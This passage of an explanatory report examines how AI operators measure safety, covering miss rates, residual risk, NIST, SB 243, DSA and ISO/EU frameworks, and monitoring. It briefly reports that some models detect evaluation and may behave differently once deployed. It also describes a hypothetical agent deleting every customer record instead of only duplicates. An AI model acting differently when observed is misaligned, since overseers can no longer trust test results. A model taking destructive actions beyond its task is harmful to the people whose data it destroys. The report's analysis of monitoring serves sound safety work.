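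The estimates also don't show how often ChatGPT responded badly. OpenAI reported a 65% fall in undesirable responses about suicide and self-harm but didn't give the starting level. In a separate test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the updated model met OpenAI's standard 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose those conversations because models tend to fail on them, so multiplying the 9% failure rate by the number of distressed users would probably overstate the number of bad answers.

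OpenAI published similar estimates for signs of psychosis or mania (0.07% of weekly users) and emotional reliance on ChatGPT (0.15%). Adding the three estimates together would count people who show more than one of these signs multiple times. OpenAI expects to keep changing its definitions and methods, and warns that later figures may not be comparable. Running the old and new methods side by side, as with a classifier upgrade, would solve this.

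### The promised Community Safety Report

OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and another every six months. According to Rijo, it will describe how the company detects and responds to violence and other safety issues, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". OpenAI hasn't said which data, and it hasn't committed to publishing the number of banned accounts, the number of chats that ChatGPT ends automatically, or how often its age-prediction system is wrong.

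OpenAI's count of police referrals had no denominator, and a count of chats ended for fixation on violence would have the same weakness. Readers would learn much more if OpenAI had people review a random sample of those chats and published the share that ChatGPT had ended by mistake.

### What the law requires companies to report

California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to count how often they refer users to crisis services. With some exemptions, the law covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Operators must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026).

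From 1 July 2027, operators must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many of these referral notices they issued in the previous calendar year, along with their procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The first reports should therefore cover 2026, so operators that haven't been counting this year may already have a gap in their records. The office must post data from the reports online.

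The count will be difficult to interpret. One person might see the same notice 30 times, and an operator whose software shows a hotline number whenever someone mentions death will report more notices than a competitor that shows it more selectively. Dividing by the number of users would help a little, but the law allows the report to contain "only the information listed" (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22603*), and the number of users isn't listed. An operator could still publish that number separately.

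Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* notes that SB 243 also requires operators to measure suicidal thoughts with evidence-based methods but doesn't specify which methods qualify. An earlier draft would have required regular audits by independent third parties, according to a California Legislature analysis. The final law doesn't require them, so operators can report counts to the state without an outside check.

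Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU has required companies since July 2025 to use a standard template for their transparency reports. The template covers complaints, reversals, response times and the accuracy of automated tools. Companies have to break the figures down by type of content, country and month, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*.

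AI companies' figures aren't necessarily comparable even when the companies use a common template. OpenAI's 2025 report covers ChatGPT as a whole, its catalogue of custom chatbots, its developer forum and a video generator. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the features of Claude.ai that fall under the DSA, and spans eight months instead of twelve. It also includes web addresses that Anthropic's search provider blocked at Anthropic's direction. Anthropic says the template isn't always suitable for a service like Claude.ai. When OpenAI both removes a piece of content and closes the account, it counts two actions, so its total can exceed the number of violations.

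### Whether every company should publish the same figures

The best argument for common public metrics is that companies otherwise choose their own and can change them at will. With agreed definitions, Amazon would have had to list matches in training data separately from new AI-generated images, and journalists and legislators would probably not have spent six months worrying about the wrong problem. Common rates would also help companies, since an operator with a 10% miss rate has little idea whether that is good or bad by industry standards.

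Critics could fairly reply that people would use the figures to rank companies. Amazon looked like the worst offender in 2025 partly because it was checking its training data, while a company that checked nothing would have had nothing to report. Adding denominators wouldn't entirely solve this. A companion app for lonely people will have more users in distress than a coding assistant, however well it treats them, and two companies with different policies can label the same message differently.

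Running the same labelled messages through every company's filter would make the comparison fairer, but it wouldn't show how well each filter performs on messages from that company's own users. For live services, it is usually most useful to compare a company's own figures from one period to the next, noting any change in method.

Public metrics could also encourage over-blocking. Lowering the threshold in our first table halved the number of misses, from 1,000 to 500, but blocked another 99,900 harmless messages, about 200 for every extra violation caught. If the company had to publish only its miss rate, it would look twice as good. Publishing the false-positive rate as well would show that it had doubled from 1% to 2%. Requiring both rates seems much better than requiring neither, because companies already have reasons to over-block after a scandal and to under-block when customers complain.

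Published miss rates could also show abusers where the filters are weak, though this risk is easy to exaggerate because anyone with an account can try a dozen wordings and see which ones get an answer. A yearly miss rate for illicit advice would barely help them. A table of miss rates by language or type of disguise would help much more, because it would show which wordings to try first. A company could publish the overall rate and give the table only to a regulator or an auditor.

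## What risk management frameworks ask safety metrics to show

An operator that knows its miss rate still has to decide whether the rate is low enough. NIST deals with this in MEASURE 2.6, the part of its AI Risk Management Framework about safety. It is only three sentences long, but it asks for six things:

1. The operator regularly evaluates the system for the safety risks it identified under Map.
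2. It shows that the system is safe and that residual risk stays within its risk tolerance, the level of risk it has decided in advance to bear.
3. The system can fail safely, particularly outside the limits of its knowledge.
4. Safety metrics reflect the system's reliability and robustness.
5. They reflect real-time monitoring.
6. They reflect response times when the system fails.

MEASURE 2.6 doesn't mention content safety scores, blocks or bans. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a companion volume known as the Generative AI Profile, suggests seven actions for MEASURE 2.6, and none of them names a content score either. The two closest are to review outputs for safety and to check that the system can monitor its outputs. An operator that offers moderation figures as evidence for MEASURE 2.6 must therefore make its own argument that they are relevant, and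 that argument is much stronger for some of the six items than for others.

### Evaluating the risks on the list

Suppose our operator runs its chatbot for a chain of shops and has listed three risks under Map: advice to thieves, threats against staff, and false statements about when staff may detain a suspect. Azure's four graded categories would cover the threats. The theft advice and the false statements would probably score low in all four, however many the chatbot produced. A monthly table of Azure's scores could therefore look complete while leaving two of the three risks unevaluated.

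Moderation records also cover only what users have sent so far. The Profile's actions include checking how the system handles requests that could lead to extortion, cyberattacks or weapons, and regularly looking for ways around its safeguards. An operator should find out how the chatbot responds to questions about weapons before a real user asks one. Moderation records can still help the operator choose tests. If reviewers notice people hiding requests for theft advice inside poems, the operator can test poems that hide requests from other categories too.

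Test results may not show how a model behaves in real use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently once deployed. Figures from live use are a partial check on this. In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that it says supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI security. This is another reason to evaluate a system regularly instead of once before release, at least for security.

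### Calculating residual risk

For harmful content, the residual risk over a given period is roughly:

residual risk = messages × prevalence × miss rate × average harm of a miss

In our running example, the figures for a month are:

10,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.10 × 20 = 20,000

The first three numbers give the 1,000 violations that the filter missed, which a count of blocks wouldn't reveal. The 20 comes from our threshold examples, in which a miss was 20 times as harmful as a wrongful block.

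The operator knows the number of messages exactly, and it can estimate prevalence and the miss rate from labelled samples. Average harm is the hardest to estimate because the record doesn't show what a user did with an answer. A few messages can also dominate the average. Suppose the 1,000 misses were:

| Missed violations | Number | Harm of each | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 900 | 1 | 900 |
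| Advice on theft | 99 | 20 | 1,980 |
| Help with an attack | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

One message, the attack, accounts for 78% of the harm. An upgrade that caught half of the insults would cut the number of misses by 45% but the residual risk by only 3.5%. A random sample of 100,000 unflagged messages would have about a 1% chance of including the attack. The operator therefore has to rely mainly on tests and outside reports for the rarest and worst harms.

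The chatbot's own refusals also reduce the average harm. If it declined 80% of the violating requests that the filter missed, the average would fall from 20 to 4, and the residual risk from 20,000 to 4,000. But a request disguised well enough to get past the filter may well get past the chatbot too. A refusal rate measured on plainly worded requests would therefore make the residual risk look too low.

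### Showing that the risk is within tolerance

Under MEASURE 2.6, the operator should demonstrate safety, which is harder than producing an estimate below the limit. Suppose the operator will tolerate 20,000 units of harm a month, or 1,000 misses at 20 units each. Reviewers label 100,000 unflagged messages and find eight violations, which suggests about 790 misses and 15,800 units. This estimate is below the limit, but the 95% range is about 340 to 1,560 misses, and 1,560 misses would be 31,200 units.

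The whole range would fall below 1,000 misses only if reviewers found three violations or fewer. An operator whose filter is only slightly better than its tolerance requires will rarely be able to prove this, so the operator needs a much better filter or a much larger sample.

The formula also leaves out the harm the filter does when it wrongly blocks content. NIST's Map function says an organisation should examine the costs of an AI system's errors, financial or otherwise, and wrongful blocks are such errors. The next table counts each wrongful block as 1 unit.

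| | Harm from misses | Harm from wrongful blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200,000 | 0 | 200,000 |
| Our filter | 20,000 | 99,900 | 119,900 |
| Same filter with a lower threshold | 10,000 | 199,800 | 209,800 |

Our filter prevents 90% of the harm from violations but reduces the total harm by only 40%. Lowering the threshold halves the harm from misses but raises the total harm above what it would be with no filter. An operator that compared only the harm from misses with its risk tolerance would conclude that the lower threshold was safer.

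### Failing safely

A filter can fail by going offline, and good records show how many messages went unchecked. In our earlier outage example, the system failed open and let through about 100 violating messages. The filter would normally have caught 90 of them, so the month's misses rose from 1,000 to about 1,090. An operator can calculate this increase only if it stores the filter's error messages.

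The chatbot can also fail by answering a question it has no information about. Suppose a shop worker asks whether two cleaning products are safe to mix. If the chatbot has no information on this, it should say so and tell the worker to check the labels. If it says without any basis that the mixture is harmless, somebody could get hurt, but the polite answer would probably score close to zero in every harm category.

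Moderation records are of little use here unless someone complains. The operator has to ask the chatbot questions outside its intended subject and have experts check the answers. Another NIST outcome, MAP 2.2, is to document the system's knowledge limits, which would help the operator decide what to ask.

### Reliability, monitoring and response times

Reliability means performing as required for a period of time under given conditions, and robustness means continuing to perform well when conditions change. Records are good evidence of a filter's reliability if the operator labels a new sample every month and compares error rates for each language and classifier version.

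The operator has to test robustness deliberately. It could take 1,000 confirmed violations from its records, have people reword or translate them, and run the new versions through the filter. If the filter flagged only 600, it would have missed 40% of the violations after fairly simple changes. Even this result would probably overstate the filter's robustness, because the filter had caught all the original messages.

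Content filters provide their best evidence for real-time monitoring, because they check messages as people use the system. But a filter that stopped recognising threats after an upgrade would still score every message on time, so the operator has to monitor the filter too. The operator could randomly draw 200 messages an hour from a large set of known violations and send them through the live filter. A filter with 90% recall should flag about 180 of them. Fewer than 167 flags would be very unlikely by chance and should set off an alarm.

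MEASURE 2.6 is about responses to the AI system's failures, such as a harmful answer that reached a user or a ban that the user didn't deserve. Response times are easy to calculate from a record with timestamps, but for this purpose they should be measured from when the failure happened. Blocking a user's threat within a second isn't a response to a failure, because the system worked.

Response time depends heavily on when measurement starts. For Discord's mistaken bans, it could be a few days from the weekend when the problem got the company's attention, or about two months from the first mistaken ban. Violations that nobody notices have no response time, so an operator that finds more of its old failures may see its average response time rise.

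### Matching the Profile's actions to moderation records

The Profile's suggestions for other parts of the framework relate more closely to content moderation. In the table, "stated" means the link is in NIST's wording, and "inferred" means it is a reasonable extension. In the codes, MS stands for Measure and MG for Manage.

| Part of the framework | Suggestion | What scores and records can supply | Link |
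|---|---|---|---|
| MS-2.8-001 | Compile statistics on actual policy violations | Confirmed violations by category and language | Stated |
| MS-2.11-002 | Measure how common denigrating content is, for example by labelling a sample of live traffic | Prevalence from labelled samples | Stated for denigrating content, inferred for other harms |
| MS-2.13-001 | Show that pre-deployment metrics measure what they claim to | Validity checks on live scores | Inferred |
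| MG-3.2-005 | Use filters against harmful content, including CSAM | Evidence that a filter was running, and its error rates | Stated for the filter, inferred for the error rates |
| MG-3.2-008 | Use human moderation where appropriate | Numbers of reviews, reversals and disagreements | Stated for the moderation, inferred for the figures |
| MG-4.3-002 | Record and track reported errors, near-misses and negative impacts | Successful appeals, stopped answers and linked incidents | Stated for the tracking, inferred for what counts |
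| MEASURE 2.6 | The six items at the start of this section | Partial evidence for most of them | Inferred |

The word "actual" in MS-2.8-001 makes a large difference because only about one in twelve of our filter's flags was an actual violation. An operator therefore shouldn't report its flags under this action.

MS-2.13-001 covers only metrics used before release. Llama Guard 3's scores for blank answers showed that live scores need the same check, so it makes sense for operators to apply the action after release too, but they shouldn't say that NIST requires it.

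NIST does not specify what counts as a near-miss. A harmful answer that the chatbot wrote and the output filter stopped seems a clear case, because one safeguard failed and another worked. A blocked question is less clear, because the chatbot might have declined it anyway. The operator could test whether it would have by giving the chatbot a sample of blocked questions in a closed test environment.

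Counting near-misses (harmful answers that the output filter blocks) separately gives a better warning than counting all blocks. Suppose the filter stops 450 harmful answers one month and lets 50 through, then stops 900 the next month and lets 100 through. If it also blocks 100,000 harmless messages each month, its total number of blocks rises by less than half a percent. The near-misses double, which correctly suggests that the chatbot is writing more harmful answers and that more of them are reaching users.

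### Risks that content scores barely touch

The Profile lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. The usual harm categories mainly cover two of them: dangerous, violent or hateful content, and obscene or abusive content. Some filters also cover part of a third, information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Content scores are poor evidence about most of the other risks.

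False information is the most obvious gap. If the chatbot tells a shop manager that the law lets staff lock a suspected thief in a storeroom overnight, the manager could commit a crime by following the advice. A content filter looks for harmful subjects and language, so it might well give this answer the same score as an accurate one. Finding the mistake requires someone who knows the law, or software that compares the answer with a trusted source.

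Privacy leaks are difficult to measure because they depend on who receives the information. Software can recognise a home address, but the same address is harmless in a customer's own order confirmation and dangerous in an answer to that customer's violent former partner. A count of detected addresses includes both cases, so to identify leaks, the operator also has to record who asked and whether that person was entitled to the information.

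Emotional dependence usually develops over weeks. NIST includes "emotional entanglement" in a broader risk about how people relate to AI systems. A chatbot that says "I'm always here for you" every night may be comforting one user and replacing another's friends, but the words will get the same low content score in both cases. The operator could look for the difference in how often and how late people use the service, or ask a sample of them about it.

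Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with other software, can do harm without writing anything objectionable. An agent asked to remove duplicate customers from a database might instead delete every customer with a neutrally worded, one-line command. The harm depends on which records it affected and whether anyone can restore them, so the operator has to log the agent's actions and their results. The Profile dates from July 2024 and doesn't list harmful actions by agents as a separate risk, though it mentions autonomous agents among the security threats to assess.

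NIST addresses these gaps in MEASURE 1.1, under which organisations document the risks they will not or cannot measure. The Profile suggests they also explain why. Our operator could publish its miss rate for threats and state alongside it that it has no measure of false legal advice. That would be more honest than a single "safety score" for the chatbot, and it would show managers where to spend money on new tests.

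### What NIST found about live monitoring

AI 800-4, by Rao and colleagues, is NIST's main account of how organisations monitor AI systems after release. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by experts from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 people from universities and industry. The researchers began with 23 papers and added others from those papers' references and the attendees' suggestions, for a total of 87. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop comments by theme, and the researchers sorted excerpts from the papers the same way.

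The study divides monitoring into six categories. The last column shows where content moderation seems to fit, which is an inference.

| Category | What it covers | Example from content moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Changes in the filter's recall |
| Operational | Whether the service and its infrastructure remain available | Messages that went unchecked during an outage |
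| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Signs of emotional dependence |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Attempts to get around the filter |
| Compliance | Laws, standards and other rules | Violations of the usage policy |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Thefts that the chatbot made easier |

Content moderation appears to produce evidence for several categories, but a dashboard of blocks mostly covers compliance and some of security. Compliance and operational monitoring also received relatively little attention in the workshops and papers. Rao and colleagues list minimal tracking of terms-of-service violations as a gap, and one workshop attendee said many organisations weren't checking whether people had adapted their models to produce CSAM.

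The researchers report that organisations struggle to collect logs from systems whose parts run in different places. Our operator would face this problem in matching records from a classifier, a chatbot and an account system, each from a different supplier. Logging multiple agents is harder still, because communication delays make it impossible to record the state of all of them at the same instant.

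Attendees also said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring, and that it was often unclear what to measure. They wanted agreed baselines, and thresholds for when a change was large enough to need action. Correct labels for live data are often late, expensive or unavailable. One attendee said that recording uncertainty was "underappreciated, in fact, ignored", which fits the lack of error ranges in the figures that AI companies publish.

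These are reports of what people said and wrote, so they don't establish how common each problem is. The attendees chose to come to workshops on monitoring and may have cared about it more than most of their colleagues, so the typical organisation could be doing worse. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, lists open questions, including how often to monitor, whether to do more for riskier systems, and how to combine automated monitoring with human checks. The study doesn't give an official sampling rate or an acceptable miss rate.

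### The framework's revision

NIST's draft SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 is out for public comment and has not yet replaced the 2023 version. NIST could reword or renumber the outcomes in MEASURE 2.6 in the final text. An operator that maps its metrics to the framework should therefore record which version it used, as it would for a content policy.

Despite its name, the new framework probably isn't limited to machines far more intelligent than people. NIST now uses "super intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence", and *Super intelligence* (2017), its general page on its work in the field, is illustrated with symbols for health, cars and manufacturing. An ordinary shop chatbot would presumably still be within the framework's scope.

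NIST is also working on how organisations respond to incidents. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants. It covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Planned or possible work includes updating NIST's guidelines on cybersecurity incidents, improving the collection of evidence, and clarifying what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for. Clearer responsibilities could help our operator, which depends on other companies for some of the evidence it would need after an incident.

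### ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU code

Two other documents deal with the same questions. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how organisations manage their AI systems. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps companies comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to providers of the most capable models, so it could cover the company that supplies our chatbot's model but not the chain of shops.

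| | AI Risk Management Framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Voluntary, with certification available | Voluntary, but backed by binding law |
| Monitoring | Outcomes to achieve | The organisation decides what to measure, how and when, and keeps the results | Providers gather evidence about severe risks after release |
| Incidents | Track, respond and communicate | Plan how to inform users | Report serious incidents to the authorities by set deadlines |
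| Limit on harm | Set by the organisation | Set by the organisation | Set by the provider |

ISO/IEC 42001 adds scrutiny by an outside certification body, which can check that our operator chose its metrics, collected the results, audited itself and corrected problems. The standard's controls include monitoring systems in use and keeping event logs, though an organisation can omit a control if it justifies doing so. If the operator said it would measure its miss rate, a certificate would therefore be good evidence that it does, but wouldn't mean that the rate was low.

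The EU code is stricter about incidents. A provider has two days to make a first report if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. The deadlines also apply if the provider has good reason to suspect its model caused the incident. They start when the provider learns of the model's involvement, so poor monitoring may give it more time to report.

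The code gives content moderation figures only a small role because it concentrates on severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation of people. A single death plausibly linked to a conversation could trigger a report, while even thousands of blocked insults wouldn't. The provider would then need records of the conversation, the scores and the action taken, and might have to get some of them from the company that ran the chatbot.

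### Does a framework need numerical limits?

None of the three documents sets a maximum miss rate. Critics of voluntary frameworks argue that this lets companies do the paperwork without making anyone safer. Suppose our operator tolerates 500 missed violations a month and finds that it misses 1,000. It could improve the filter, or it could raise its tolerance to 1,500 and report that residual risk is within the limit. Either way, the operator would appear to satisfy MEASURE 2.6.

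Operators could abuse the Profile's individual actions in the same way. A content filter can be rule-based, so an operator could truthfully claim to have followed MG-3.2-005 after installing a short list of banned words. Attendees at NIST's workshops had similar doubts. Rao and colleagues quote one who asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring when so many compliance failures occur.

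Defenders of the frameworks reply that the right limit depends on how people use the system. Rao and colleagues also found support for this view, and they list the way monitoring varies with use as one of the main barriers to common methods. For example, a law that allowed every service 100 missed violations per million messages would apply the same limit to very different uses.

| Service | Violations per million messages | Miss rate | Missed per million | Result |
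|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our chatbot | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | Passes |
| Companion app for people in distress | 10,000 | 2% | 200 | Fails |
| Homework helper with no filter | 50 | 100% | 50 | Passes |

The companion app has by far the best filter, yet it is the only one to fail. A limit on the miss rate would fix that, but the homework helper would then have to build a filter to catch 50 violations, and that filter might wrongly block thousands of messages. Either limit would also give companies a reason to narrow their policies, since a message that no longer violates the policy can't count as a miss.

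This is a good argument against setting one limit for everybody, but it doesn't justify letting each company change its limit after seeing the results. Under MAP 1.5, NIST already expects organisations to determine and document their risk tolerances, and the Profile suggests comparing outputs with a "pre-defined" tolerance. The weakness is that organisations can carry out the framework's functions in any order and don't have to show their tolerances to anyone outside before measuring.

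A company could deal with most of this by writing down its limit, its definition of a violation and its sampling method before it labels any messages, then giving a dated copy to an outside assessor. It could still change the limit later, for example if it started serving children, but it would have to publish the old limit and the reason for the change. Regulators could go further and set limits for particular uses, such as medical advice or companion apps for teenagers, where the services are similar enough for one limit to be fair.
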